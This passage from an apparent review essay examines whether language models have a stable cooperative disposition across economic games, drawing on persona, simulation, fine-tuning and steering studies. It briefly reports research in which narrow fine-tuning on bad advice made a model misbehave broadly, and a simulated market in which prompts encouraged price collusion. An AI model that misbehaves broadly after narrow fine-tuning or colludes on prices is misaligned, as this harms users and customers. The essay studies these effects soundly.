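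Affonso's data could support more analysis than his paper reports. He has published the choices from every round, and his battery has all the cooperation games of the human studies, plus ultimatum and third-party punishment games, but not second-party punishment. Scoring only the first round of each game would remove the influence of the partner's earlier moves, and comparing models that faced the same set of opponents would remove another source of difference. The resulting table would have one row per model and one column per game, but still only 25 rows, some of them for closely related models.

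## Cooperation across games when each persona is one unit

Researchers can avoid the shortage of independent models by prompting one model to play thousands of personas and treating each persona as a unit. Whether these data can show a cooperative phenotype depends on where the differences between personas come from.

### From labels to type vectors

Early studies used a few broad labels. In 2023, Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 prompts that described altruistic, cooperative, competitive or self-interested players and had it play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making* (2024) reports that its opponents were four simple bots. One always cooperated, one always defected, and two made a fixed opening move and then copied the model's previous choice. The model did not adjust properly to its opponents. GPT-3.5 is several generations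 old, and the study is now mainly of historical interest.

The trust-game study *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, also with models from 2023, came closer to a comparison across games. Its human data came from 82 women who had also played a dictator game. The researchers classed women who gave less than 5 of 50 units as selfish and those who gave at least 15 as unselfish, with about 30% of the women in each group. With a selfish persona, all the models showed less trust and reciprocity than the selfish women. They therefore trusted less than low dictator giving would predict in people, although the word "selfish" may describe someone more extreme than a low giver.

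Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, replaced such labels with numbers. Their prompt gives the model a profile that sets each trait at a level from 1 to 5, such as altruism 2 and risk aversion 4. They call the list of levels, here (2, 4), a type vector. They used five traits (altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust), which allow 3,125 (5⁵) full profiles.

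Each profile played ten roles. Four come from cooperation games: the dictator, the investor and the banker (the trustor and trustee under other names), and the public goods player. The ultimatum responder is the only role that can punish. The other five are the ultimatum proposer and the players in two games about how much to produce or fish, a number-guessing contest, and the bomb game. In the bomb game, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and earns a point for each, but loses everything if one contains the bomb. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 one profile and the rules of one game at a time and collected ten answers for each pairing, so only the profile carried over between games.

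When altruism was the only trait in the profile, higher altruism increased giving in the dictator, investor, banker and public goods roles. It had little effect in the bomb game, where there is nobody to help. Jackson and colleagues repeated this single-trait test on four newer models (Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna). For each model, they calculated 50 correlations, one for every pairing of a trait with a role. The new models' values correlated with GPT-4.1's at 0.83 to 0.88, and altruism increased giving in the four cooperative roles in all five models. Strategic sophistication had less consistent effects, though it always lowered guesses in the number contest, where more strategic players should guess lower. The newer models were tested with reasoning turned off, so the agreement may not extend to models that reason at length before choosing.

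*Interpolative Decoding* (2025) found a similar effect when it varied the strength of personality traits by interpolation instead of writing trait levels into a profile. Giving in the dictator game rose with honesty-humility and, less strongly, with agreeableness, the same order as in people. Because the study used only one game, it can't show whether generosity carries over to other games.

### Fitting personas to real players

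Jackson and colleagues compared the personas with 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in more than 35 countries. The data come from MobLab, a platform instructors use to run economic games with their classes. Most of the players were therefore students, and many did not play for real money.

Without a profile, GPT-4.1 gave the same one or two answers almost every time in each game, whereas people's choices varied widely. The researchers then mixed personas, weighting the profiles so that the mixture's choices matched people's as closely as possible. With three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust), the two distributions largely overlapped in most games, and adding a fourth and fifth trait helped little.

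But they chose the weights separately for each game. Generous personas could make up 30% of the mixture in the dictator game and 60% in the public goods game, and both distributions could still fit. The result extends the level match from averages to whole distributions, but it doesn't test whether the same individuals are generous in both games.

A harder test required a single profile to match all of a person's choices, using the 1,734 people who had played at least five roles. The error was the average gap between the person's choices and the persona's, as a share of each game's range. The median error was 0.288 without a profile and 0.132 with the best single trait, and most of the improvement came within three traits. If an error of up to 0.10 counts as a match, 448 people matched no profile. Nearly 70% of the rest needed at most two traits.

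The best-fitting profiles fell into fewer than a dozen clusters. The largest was moderate on every trait. Another combined high fairness (an average of 4.3) with high risk aversion (4.0), and two others combined very high fairness with low risk aversion and low trust. The clusters the researchers describe differ mainly in fairness, risk aversion, trust and strategic sophistication, rather than falling along a single scale from selfish to cooperative. This is weak evidence against a general factor, because a profile fitted to five or six choices is imprecise and, as in the Barcelona study, the method may exaggerate how separate the groups are.

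### Who supplies the variation

Altruism affects the four cooperative roles, so a general factor is practically certain to appear across any set of personas that differ in altruism. This factor would look like the human result but mean something else, for the reason given below.

1. All the rows share the same weights and game instructions, so once the researcher averages several runs, the lasting differences between rows come from the profiles.
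2. The researcher decides which traits the profiles contain, which levels they take, and how often those levels occur together.
3. The profile gives no instructions for any particular game. The step from "altruism 4" to an amount of money in each game comes from what the model learned in training.

These premises imply that the correlation between two games comes from the researcher's choice of profiles and the model's associations with the words in them. A general factor would therefore measure how the model portrays altruistic people, not whether the model itself has a cooperative disposition.

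The correlation between games depends on which personas the researcher chooses, as an invented example shows. Suppose each additional level of altruism adds 10 points to both dictator giving and public goods contributions, and each additional level of trust adds 10 points to public goods contributions only. If only altruism varies, the two games correlate at 1. If altruism and trust vary independently across all five levels, the correlation is 0.71. If the researcher uses only the middle three levels of altruism and all five of trust, it drops to 0.50, although the model plays each profile as before.

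The correlation between cooperation and punishment also depends on the profiles. In the data of Jackson and colleagues, fairness was the single trait that best fit both dictators and ultimatum responders. If a higher fairness level raises both the gift and the smallest acceptable offer, as one would expect, generosity and punishment will rise together across personas that differ only in fairness. Adding traits that affect only one of the two decisions would weaken the correlation. Neither result could count as replicating the near-zero human correlation unless the researcher had an independent reason for choosing that set of profiles. A confidence interval wouldn't solve this problem, because a complete grid of profiles isn't a sample from any population.

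The most doubtful part of the argument is the claim that the model draws on a picture of altruistic people. Jackson and colleagues warn that changing a trait's level may alter several things inside the model, and that the prompted traits need not mean what their names suggest. They also tried traits unrelated to the games, such as a fondness for the smell of old books, and even one such trait substantially improved the fit to individuals. Changing its level made the model's choices vary, which gave the matching procedure more to choose from. A better fit is therefore poor evidence that a trait's name has its ordinary meaning.

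The pattern across games is better evidence. If high numbers in the profile merely encouraged high numbers in the answers, higher altruism scores would also have raised the number of boxes opened in the bomb game, and higher strategic sophistication scores would not have lowered guesses in the number contest. The model seems to connect altruism with helping. The factor is therefore informative about what the model has learned, which is a separate question from how it behaves without an assigned persona.

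### Testing the picture against real people

A defender of persona studies can reply that the model may link behaviour across games correctly, and that fitting one profile to one person tests this. The researcher doesn't control how a real person's dictator gift relates to their public goods contribution, so if the model linked the two games incorrectly, a profile fitted to the gift would fail to predict the contribution. This is a good reply in principle, because the joint behaviour of real people can contradict the model.

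The close fits alone are not conclusive, because the procedure picks the best of up to 3,125 profiles for a person with as few as five choices. Predicting a game left out of the fit is a better test. Jackson and colleagues held out one game at a time, found the profile that best matched the person's other choices, and used it to predict the held-out choice. For comparison, they trained a machine-learning model on how other people had played the held-out game.

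When the researchers chose the best number of traits for each game, the personas' error was 1.11 times the trained model's. Using a random person's choice as the prediction gave 1.43 times the trained model's error. The personas used no data from the held-out game, but the researchers chose the number of traits after seeing the held-out results, which makes the 1.11 less impressive. The table gives the cooperative roles' errors relative to the trained model, using the same traits for every game, so lower is better.

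| Held-out role | Random person's choice | Strategic sophistication only | Altruism and fairness | All five traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 1.29 | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Investor | 1.30 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.36 |
| Banker | 1.51 | 1.18 | 1.40 | 1.51 |
| Public goods | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| All ten roles | 1.43 | 1.24 | 1.27 | 1.35 |

With all five traits, the personas predicted the four cooperative decisions about as badly as picking another player's choice at random. Profiles based on altruism and fairness predicted better for the dictator and the banker, but not noticeably better for the other two roles. Profiles that contained only strategic sophistication predicted best in all four roles, though that trait generally had weaker effects on choices than the others. So the personas' success on held-out games doesn't come from the link between altruism and giving.

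A random person's choice is also an easy benchmark to beat, since predicting the median choice for everyone would usually do better. The median's error would be 29% smaller than a random draw's if choices had a bell-shaped distribution, and 25% smaller if they were evenly spread. That would reduce the figure of 1.43 to about 1.0 to 1.1. The estimate is rough because human choices are lumpier than either distribution, but it suggests that predicting the median for everyone would do about as well as the best personas.

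This result would weaken the reply but not refute it. People's choices in one game are only weakly related to their choices in another, so even an exact account of how generosity carries over between games could predict little from five decisions. A more sensitive test would compare the correlations between games among the 1,734 people with those among their fitted personas. Jackson and colleagues compare distributions, matching errors and prediction errors, but not correlations between games. Even with such a test, their data on punishment would be thin, because only one of the ten roles involves punishing.

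### Simulations of particular people

Researchers can also avoid choosing the profiles themselves by basing each one on a real person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* did this for 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours, and the participants then completed surveys and played a dictator game, both roles of a trust game, a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma for money. Claude Opus 5.5 imitated each person using different sets of information, including a short demographic description, the interview, or the interview and survey answers together.

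Interviews and surveys clearly improved predictions of people's attitudes and personality, but not of their choices in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error for the games was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and using the participants' own choices two weeks later gave 0.21.

| | Demographics | Interview | Interview and surveys | Participants |
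|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share sent in the trust game | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Share contributed to the public good | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 98% | 75% | 70% | 64% |
| Spread of choices across people, relative to participants | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The simulations' averages were close to the model's behavior with an empty profile. With no information about a person, the model sent half its money, contributed half to the public good and always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Adding interviews and survey answers lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma toward the human rate but barely changed the averages in the other two games.

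The narrowed spread matters more for a factor analysis. The last row gives ratios of standard deviations. Squaring them shows that simulations based on interviews had about 18% of the human variance in a typical game, and those based on demographics about 7%. Narrowing doesn't change a correlation if everyone's score moves towards the average by the same proportion. But when 98% of simulated people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, its correlations with other games depend on the remaining 2%.

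The remaining variation was very stable. The researchers ran the interview simulations twice for 200 participants, and scores from the two runs correlated at 0.84 on average within each game, compared with 0.44 for the participants' own choices two weeks apart. A study that looked only at stability would find simulated people more consistent than real ones, but it would be measuring how consistently a model responds to the same transcript.

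The researchers report averages, errors and correlations between people and their simulations within each game, but they analyze how answers go together using survey questions instead of the games. The average correlation between pairs of survey answers, ignoring sign, was 0.12 among participants, 0.21 in simulations built from interviews and surveys, and 0.36 in simulations built from demographics. Part of the excess arises because simulations lack the random noise in human answers. A conventional statistical predictor, which also lacks that noise, exaggerated the correlations by a factor of 1.45, compared with 1.74 for the simulations built from interviews and surveys. If the same exaggeration applied to the games, a human correlation of 0.30 between two cooperation games would become about 0.5 among the simulations, and the general factor would be too strong.

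Fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers reduced the error in the games to 0.24, the lowest of any method, by predicting nearly the same choices for everyone. A version given only demographics produced identical answers for every participant in all five games, which leaves no correlations to calculate. Accuracy for individuals is therefore a poor guide to whether a simulated population reproduces the human correlations between games. The researchers share the participants' and simulations' choices for academic use, so someone could run the same factor analysis on two matching tables of 1,052 rows, though neither would include a punishment game.

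Other simulations of real people have similar weaknesses. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) took simulations built from people's answers to more than 500 questions and tested them on 19 new studies. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* summarises that study's main finding as five distortions: the simulated answers varied too little between people, followed demographic stereotypes, were less accurate for some groups, leaned toward particular ideologies, and were more rational than people's answers. The full profiles barely improved on demographics alone. Too little variation between people and a reliance on stereotypes would both affect correlations between games, though none of the five distortions is itself such a correlation.

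### Weak response to context

People also change with the situation in ways that a fixed profile may miss. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) estimated psychological traits from 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, each posting in three different communities. About 72% to 74% of the variance was within people, though this includes measurement error. In a separate test, three language models gave nearly the same answers to users with very different psychological profiles. That test measured how models respond to users, so it is only indirect evidence about how they play personas.

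In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) argue that a simulation with a fixed profile can respond only to the profile and the situation, so two people simulated from the same profile must react to a new situation in the same way, apart from chance. They prove that, under two assumptions, no amount of detail or model size lets such a system reproduce the reactions specific to a person. In their tests on Reddit data, fixed personas behaved almost the same in every situation and varied far less than real people. Variation came closer to the human level when the situation first selected an identity, such as parent or employee. But the variation specific to each person was close to zero in every system they tested, including their own.

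In the Miami study, most of the consistent variance in people's dictator and trustor decisions was specific to one game. Personas can reproduce some of this game-specific variance, because a trait such as risk aversion affects a trustor more than a dictator. But they will lack anything that makes a person unusually generous in one game and isn't in the profile. Their scores would then agree across games more than people's do, which would push the loadings on a general factor above the human range of about 0.4 to 0.6.

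## Whether a shared disposition explains the match

One explanation for correlated play is that each model has a cooperative disposition, a lasting property of its own that shapes its choices in every game. A general factor alone can't establish this, so a disposition should also pass three tests.

1. It holds across wordings and settings. A model that cooperates more than others in one version of a game should still do so when the labels, the wording or the surrounding task changes.
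2. It predicts conduct outside the games.
3. It acts as a common cause. Changing whatever makes a model cooperate in one cooperation game should change its play in the others. If the human pattern holds, punishment should stay about where it was.

Human studies also test stability over months, but that test means little for models. People learn, forget and have good and bad days, so a correlation of about 0.4 between cooperation now and four months later is informative. A model's weights stay the same between two test dates. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, the ten models' cooperation rates have a standard deviation of about 47 percentage points, while the sampling error of a rate from 100 runs is at most 5 points. Repeating the experiment with the same prompt would therefore produce a correlation of about 0.99, whether the models have dispositions or just fixed reactions to that prompt.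 A much lower correlation would mostly indicate that a company had changed the model behind the name.

Comparisons are informative only when the context or the weights change. Cooperation differs greatly between successive versions of some models, but those versions differ in many ways at once. Comparing a model with a copy that differs by one known training step is more useful, because any change in play must come from that step.

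### Wordings and settings

Leaving aside sampling noise, a model's cooperation rate in one setting has four parts:

rate = overall average + model effect + setting effect + combination effect

The setting effect shifts every model's rate equally, so it doesn't change the models' order. The combination effect is one model's particular reaction to one setting. A disposition can coexist with large setting effects, as it does in people, but it requires a model effect that is large compared with the combination effect.

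Labels alone can reverse how models rank on cooperation. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves without written reasoning. They then removed the game's name and replaced the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". They also generated six random social dilemmas with the neutral labels. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the first player cooperated, and its last row averages the six random games.

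| Version | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No name, same labels and payoffs | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |
| Random dilemmas, Circle and Square | 22 | 21 | 7 | 0.3 |

The least cooperative model in the named game became the most cooperative when the labels changed. Across the four models, cooperation rates in those two versions correlate at −0.90, although four models are too few for this to mean much. The models' order was more consistent across the six random dilemmas. Qwen2.5 72B had the lowest rate or tied for it in all six, and Llama 3 70B had the highest or tied for it in five. So the models may have a stable order in games with neutral labels, but it differs from their order in the named game.

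Cooperation can also change with the amount of history in the prompt. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports cooperation rates in four social dilemmas at different history lengths, using models that answer without reasoning. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time with no history, 99% with a history length of 1 and 25% with a length of 80, whereas Gemma 3 12B cooperated almost every time at every length. With no history, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 100% of the time in one dilemma and 10% in the trust game. Adding one round of history raised its trust game rate to 54%.

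The largest test of settings measured preferences instead of behavior in games. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose from pairs of options more than 1.2 million times. They posed each question either alone or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The prompt never told the model to be someone else.

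In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six qualities, such as "vibes" and life expectancy. Each pair of countries appeared 20 times in each order and context. For each model and quality, the researchers tested whether any two contexts produced different choices. They did in 37% of 300 comparisons, against about 5% expected by chance. The share was 40% for matters of taste and 31% for matters of fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most differences, in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B the fewest, in 15. Paraphrasing the question or changing the temperature had much smaller effects.

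The second experiment used choices involving 50 outcomes to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region the model treats as equal to one life in another. The broad order of categories stayed the same when the context changed, but the order within the more subjective categories did not, and the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. A gift in the dictator game also implies an exchange rate, between the player's points and the partner's. If that rate is as sensitive to context, a model's generosity in a bare prompt may be a poor guide to its generosity in the middle of a task.

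Some of these shifts are effects of the setting, and a disposition could exist despite them. All five models favoured richer countries most when the question stood alone, and shifted towards poorer countries when they were writing a video script. But a bare question, the usual format for economic games, is only one context rather than an average over contexts, and here the results for it were near one end of the range.

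Personality scores show the same mixture of stability and change. In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a standard personality questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks, programs that wrap a model in standing instructions so that it can act on its own. They collected 39,240 records in neutral conditions and 12 situations, six places such as a bar or a campus and six life events such as divorce or losing a job. Repeated neutral tests produced nearly identical scores, as expected with fixed weights.

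The situations then changed the scores by very different amounts. On its own, GPT-4o mini typically lost about 2 points of conscientiousness, on a scale that goes up to 60, in the situations that lowered it. The same model lost about 4 to 6 points in the CAMEL framework, and nearly 20 in several situations in AutoGen. A trait score therefore describes the model together with the software around it. The scores also come from questionnaire answers, and the prompts told the model to consider that it had, for example, just lost its job, so they may partly measure how a model portrays a person in that position.

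### Conduct outside the games

The most ambitious attempt to link game play to other behaviour comes from Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They tested 41 open-weight models from 12 families, with between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters. Ten copies of a model, in two groups of five, played each of six games 50 times:

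- In the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone chooses.
- In the shared-resource game, players take up to 10 tokens each from a pool of 100. The experimenters triple what is left and divide it equally.
- A second shared-resource game lets players pay 1 token to remove 2 from a member of their own group.
- In the collective-risk game, players have ten rounds to contribute 100 tokens in total. If they fall short, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses their savings.
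- In the team-production game, players pay for units they draw from a pool to do their share of the work, and one idle member ruins the whole group's output.
- In the public goods game, players divide tokens between themselves, their own group and all ten players.

A model's cooperative profile is its average choice in each game. These averages depended heavily on the game. Play was close to the best collective outcome in 64% of weakest-link games but in only 0.5% of shared-resource games and 2.4% of public goods games. Larger models came somewhat closer to the best outcome. Models that reason at length did no worse than others, unlike in some earlier studies. Rewriting the instructions in a different style had almost no effect on average, but the rewrite kept the structure of the games, and changes in the ranking of individual models were not tested.

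The raw profiles give one reason to doubt a general factor. Several small models, such as Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 1B, chose numbers near 10 almost everywhere. They took 9.5 to 10 tokens from the shared resource, which is selfish, but they also chose weakest-link efforts of 9.9 to 10 and contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round to avert the collective risk, far above the fair share of about 1.25. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 took 4.1 to 5.3 tokens, chose efforts of 6.1 to 9.5 and contributed 1.0 to 2.1 tokens a round. The group that took more from the shared resource therefore also contributed more. A factor analysis of such data could find a strong first factor that measures a habit of writing large numbers.

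Kumar and colleagues then had the same models produce scientific reports. Each project had a synthetic dataset with known answers, on ecology, faulty sensors, medical biomarkers or mapping. Four teams of two or three agents, all running on one model, prepared the data, built a predictive model, evaluated it and wrote the report. They shared a budget of $0.50 to $10. The researchers ran 17,388 projects under 3,473 combinations of model and condition. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

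The regression predicted these scores from all six game scores at once, controlling for three capability benchmarks, model size, whether the model reasons at length, the task and the budget. Each number below is the predicted change in a report's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a game score rises by one standard deviation. Every coefficient except 0.043 has a 95% interval that excludes zero.

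| Game score | Cooperative direction | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link effort | higher | 0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Collective-risk contribution | higher | 0.002 | 0.013 | −0.023 |
| Public goods, given to own group | higher | −0.052 | 0.151 | −0.268 |
| Team production, units drawn | higher | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Shared resource, tokens taken | lower | −0.065 | 0.651 | 0.043 |
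| Shared resource with sanctions, tokens taken | lower | 0.020 | −0.520 | 0.311 |

If one cooperative disposition improved teamwork, the coefficients would be positive in the first four rows and negative in the last two. Only six of the 18 have the expected sign. The team-production game is the most consistent predictor, but its interpretation is disputable. I count higher scores as cooperative because each unit costs the player who draws it and adds to the group's output, and a purely selfish player who expects others to be idle draws nothing. Kumar and colleagues instead treat drawing many units as greedy use of a shared pool.

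 On the paper's own reading, nine of the 18 would have the expected sign, which is what coin tosses would produce.

The signs of individual coefficients can mislead when predictors overlap, as the two shared-resource games surely do. A coefficient of 0.651 would move a report across two-thirds of the quality scale, which is hard to believe unless the other game's coefficient of −0.520 cancels most of it. Even combined, the two coefficients predict higher quality for greedier models, by 0.13 for a model that takes one standard deviation more in both games.

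The intervals are probably also too narrow. A model's game scores are the same in every project, so the 3,473 rows contain only 41 distinct profiles. At least five pairs of these models appear to be the same weights with reasoning off and on. The regression has 11 predictors that vary only between models, and its published equation has no term for other differences between models that affect report quality. This is pseudoreplication, and 41 related models can't support estimates as precise as those in the table.

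The human counterpart is the 2014 proofreading test, which used one overall cooperation score and measured help that required a sacrifice from the helper. Writing a good scientific report is different because the agents share a goal and gain nothing by shirking. The game scores may reflect how well a model paces itself or follows a budget. Kumar and colleagues have evidence that these scores predict performance on other work, which is useful for choosing models, but weak evidence that they reflect willingness to help.

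An experiment in the same study gave similar evidence. Prompting the agents to think about what others believe and intend moved their play in the games closer to the best collective outcome, but it only slightly improved the completeness of their science projects and did not improve accuracy or quality.

### Fine-tuning on one game

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples, which changes its weights. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o on a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. Each copy learned from 400 worked examples with different payoffs. In the self-interested copy's examples, the choice was always the one that earned it the most. In the moral copy's examples, the choice was based on two things counted equally,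 its own expected payoff and what it would earn if everyone acted as it did.

The researchers then tested both copies on that game and on two games that were not in the training data, a trust game and an ultimatum game. The table gives percentages, with human results from an earlier experiment on the same games.

| Decision | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested copy | Moral copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
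| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate first | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: return cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Trust: send | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Trust: return | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Ultimatum: offer an equal split | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Ultimatum: reject an unequal offer | 9 | 8 | 44 | 51 |

Some of the training carried over to the trust game, where returning money is a clean measure of costly help. The self-interested copy returned money 40 percentage points less often than GPT-4o. But the transfer was incomplete. The trust game is the training game with one branch removed, and a second player who has received cooperation chooses between the same two payoffs in both. Yet the copy never returned cooperation in the training game and did so more than half the time in the trust game. The moral copy could hardly become more cooperative because GPT-4o was already close to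 100%.

Punishment also changed, in a direction that neither kind of training explains. Rejecting an unequal offer always earned the responder fewer points than accepting it, yet the self-interested copy rejected 44% of such offers. It rejected the most unequal offer every time, although accepting earned 15 points and rejecting earned 10. One possible cause is the answer format. The copy learned to report its strategy as a string of ones and zeros, and the worked example in the paper ends in "1|0|0". A habit of answering 1 for the first move and 0 afterwards would lower returns in the trust game and raise rejections in the ultimatum game, even if the model's preferences had not changed.

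Lu and colleagues also tested the copies outside the games. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, GPT-4o and both copies always judged it moral to sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians. The self-interested copy became less willing to buy such a car when a family member would be on board, while the moral copy's preference stayed the same. In a simulated market with two sellers, when the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, GPT-4o set the highest prices and the moral copy the lowest. When the prompt stressed competition, the moral copy charged well below the competitive price. The training changed behavior outside the games, but the change is hard to score as cooperation, since a low price helps customers and hurts the other seller.

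Narrow training can have broad effects on a model's behavior. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in one domain made it misbehave broadly, while good advice in the same domains did not. After similar training on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misbehavior. A common cause of cooperation across games is therefore plausible in principle, although the paper did not study economic games.

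### Steering the internal representation

Researchers can also steer a model, which means changing its internal activity while it answers, without changing its weights. They find a direction in that activity that separates, say, generous answers from selfish ones, and then add or subtract it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B with a direction they took from the dictator game. They gave the model two prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish". On average, it gave away 49.1% with "generous", 22.1% with "selfish" and 46.4% with neither. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many simpler features, to find the features that differed most between the two prompts. They then combined those features into the steering direction and applied it under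 a prompt with no persona.

The direction worked in every game tested. Steering towards generosity raised public goods contributions and the amount sent in the trust game, and steering towards selfishness lowered both. The average sent in the trust game was 16.4% without steering, 43.2% with generous steering and 2.8% with selfish steering. Of the intervention studies, this one comes closest to showing that a single cause changes behaviour across several cooperation games.

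But the smallest ultimatum offer the model would accept also rose with generous steering and fell with selfish steering. In people, this measure of punishment is nearly unrelated to generosity. The result makes more sense if the direction represents fairness, because someone committed to equal splits gives more and also demands more. Steering could also be pulling answers towards the middle of the range when they are sums of money, since generous steering moved gifts towards half. Zhang and colleagues steered answers to three short arithmetic puzzles and found almost no change. This rules out a general shift in numbers, but not a pull that operates when any number is allowed, because each puzzle has one right answer.

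In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) derived a direction for altruism without using the games. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B about 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charity and helping colleagues, and compared its internal activity during altruistic and self-interested answers. Adding this direction raised the average gift in the dictator game from $15 to $55 out of $100. It also increased ultimatum offers, compensation for a past harm and cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Subtracting it had weak effects, and strong subtraction increased some offers. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one scale inside the model.

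The altruism direction was not tested on punishment, but a forgiveness direction was tested on a game in which the model could pay $5 to take $15 from a partner who had taken more than a fair share. Steering the model further towards forgiveness made its language more forgiving but its choices less forgiving. The model also became more cautious about trusting a partner who had let it down. So steering with a direction that represents a trait in a model's words can move its choices away from that trait.

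Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a direction in Llama 3 8B that moved the model from certain defection to 92.5% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. When they applied it unchanged to a stag hunt, the model shifted away from the joint project and towards the safe option. They count this as partial transfer because the direction has a graded effect on a second game. But a cooperative disposition should shift the model towards the joint project, which is the cooperative choice and correlated with other cooperation in the New Zealand data. The direction had little or no graded effect in the two other games they tried.

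| Intervention | Effect on cooperation in other games | Effect on punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested fine-tuning (Lu and colleagues) | returns in the trust game fell | rejections rose |
| Moral fine-tuning (Lu and colleagues) | little change, near the maximum already | rejections rose |
| Generosity steering (Zhang and colleagues) | public goods and trust rose | minimum acceptable offer rose |
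| Altruism steering (Sun and Zhang) | dictator giving and prisoner's dilemma rose | not tested |
| Forgiveness steering (Sun and Zhang) | trust after a betrayal fell | punishment rose |
| Cooperation steering (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos) | stag hunt cooperation fell | not tested |

### How strong the case is

The best evidence for a shared disposition is Sun and Zhang's altruism direction, which came from moral dilemmas with no games in them and still raised giving in several games. Together with the results of Zhang and colleagues, it suggests that a model uses the same internal representations in many social decisions. Differences between models also don't depend on the word "Cooperate", since *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* used neutral labels and still found very large differences. Sensitivity to context doesn't refute a disposition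 either, since people's behaviour also changes with the situation and human correlations between games are modest. A defender could say that training gives each model some level of altruism and that each game measures it with a lot of noise.

The steering experiments show that researchers can make one model more generous across games. This is a change within a model, whereas the human finding concerns differences between individuals, so the experiments don't support the claim that training sets the level. A drug that made everyone generous in every game wouldn't show that naturally generous people have more of the drug in their blood. No one has shown that models that cooperate more do so because they are further along an altruism direction.

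The case against a shared disposition rests on two results that such a disposition should have prevented. The order of models reversed when two labels changed, and punishment changed in every intervention where it was measured. The second result especially weakens the comparison with people, because half of the human finding is that cooperation and punishment are separate. A concern for fair splits, a habit of choosing certain numbers or recognition of a familiar game could each explain part of the evidence. The experiments are also narrow. The steering studies each used one model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the only fine-tuning experiment used GPT-4o. Larger and newer models might have more unified dispositions, or might be more sensitive to context, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was.

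On balance, a shared representation within a model looks likely, and a stable cooperative trait that distinguishes one model from another looks unproven and somewhat doubtful. Four experiments would help to settle the question:

1. Researchers could give all eight decisions of the human battery to at least 20 models in several of the contexts that Trhlik and colleagues used. They could then compare the size of the model effect with that of the combination effect.
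2. The 41 models of Kumar and colleagues could face a choice outside the games that costs the agent something, such as giving up its own budget to help another team. One overall cooperation score would serve as the predictor. With 41 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 before its 95% interval excludes zero, so an effect of the usual human size (0.1 to 0.3) could easily go undetected.
3. Someone could fine-tune a model on the dictator game alone and then score the other seven decisions, including second-party and third-party punishment. A control copy should learn the same answer format from examples that have nothing to do with sharing.
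4. To connect steering with natural differences, researchers could measure how much altruism steering each of many open-weight models needs to reach the same level of dictator giving. If the models share a disposition, those that need the least should also cooperate most in the other games without any steering.

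## Whether imitation of human data explains the match

Language models learn from text in which people describe sharing, argue about fairness and report the results of economic games, so a model could play like a person without having a cooperative disposition. Tracing the behaviour to training can't show whether it is imitation or a disposition, because a disposition would also come from training. The two differ in what the model's choices depend on when it plays.

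A simple disposition to help would follow one rule in every game:

help if w × (points others gain) is greater than the points it costs

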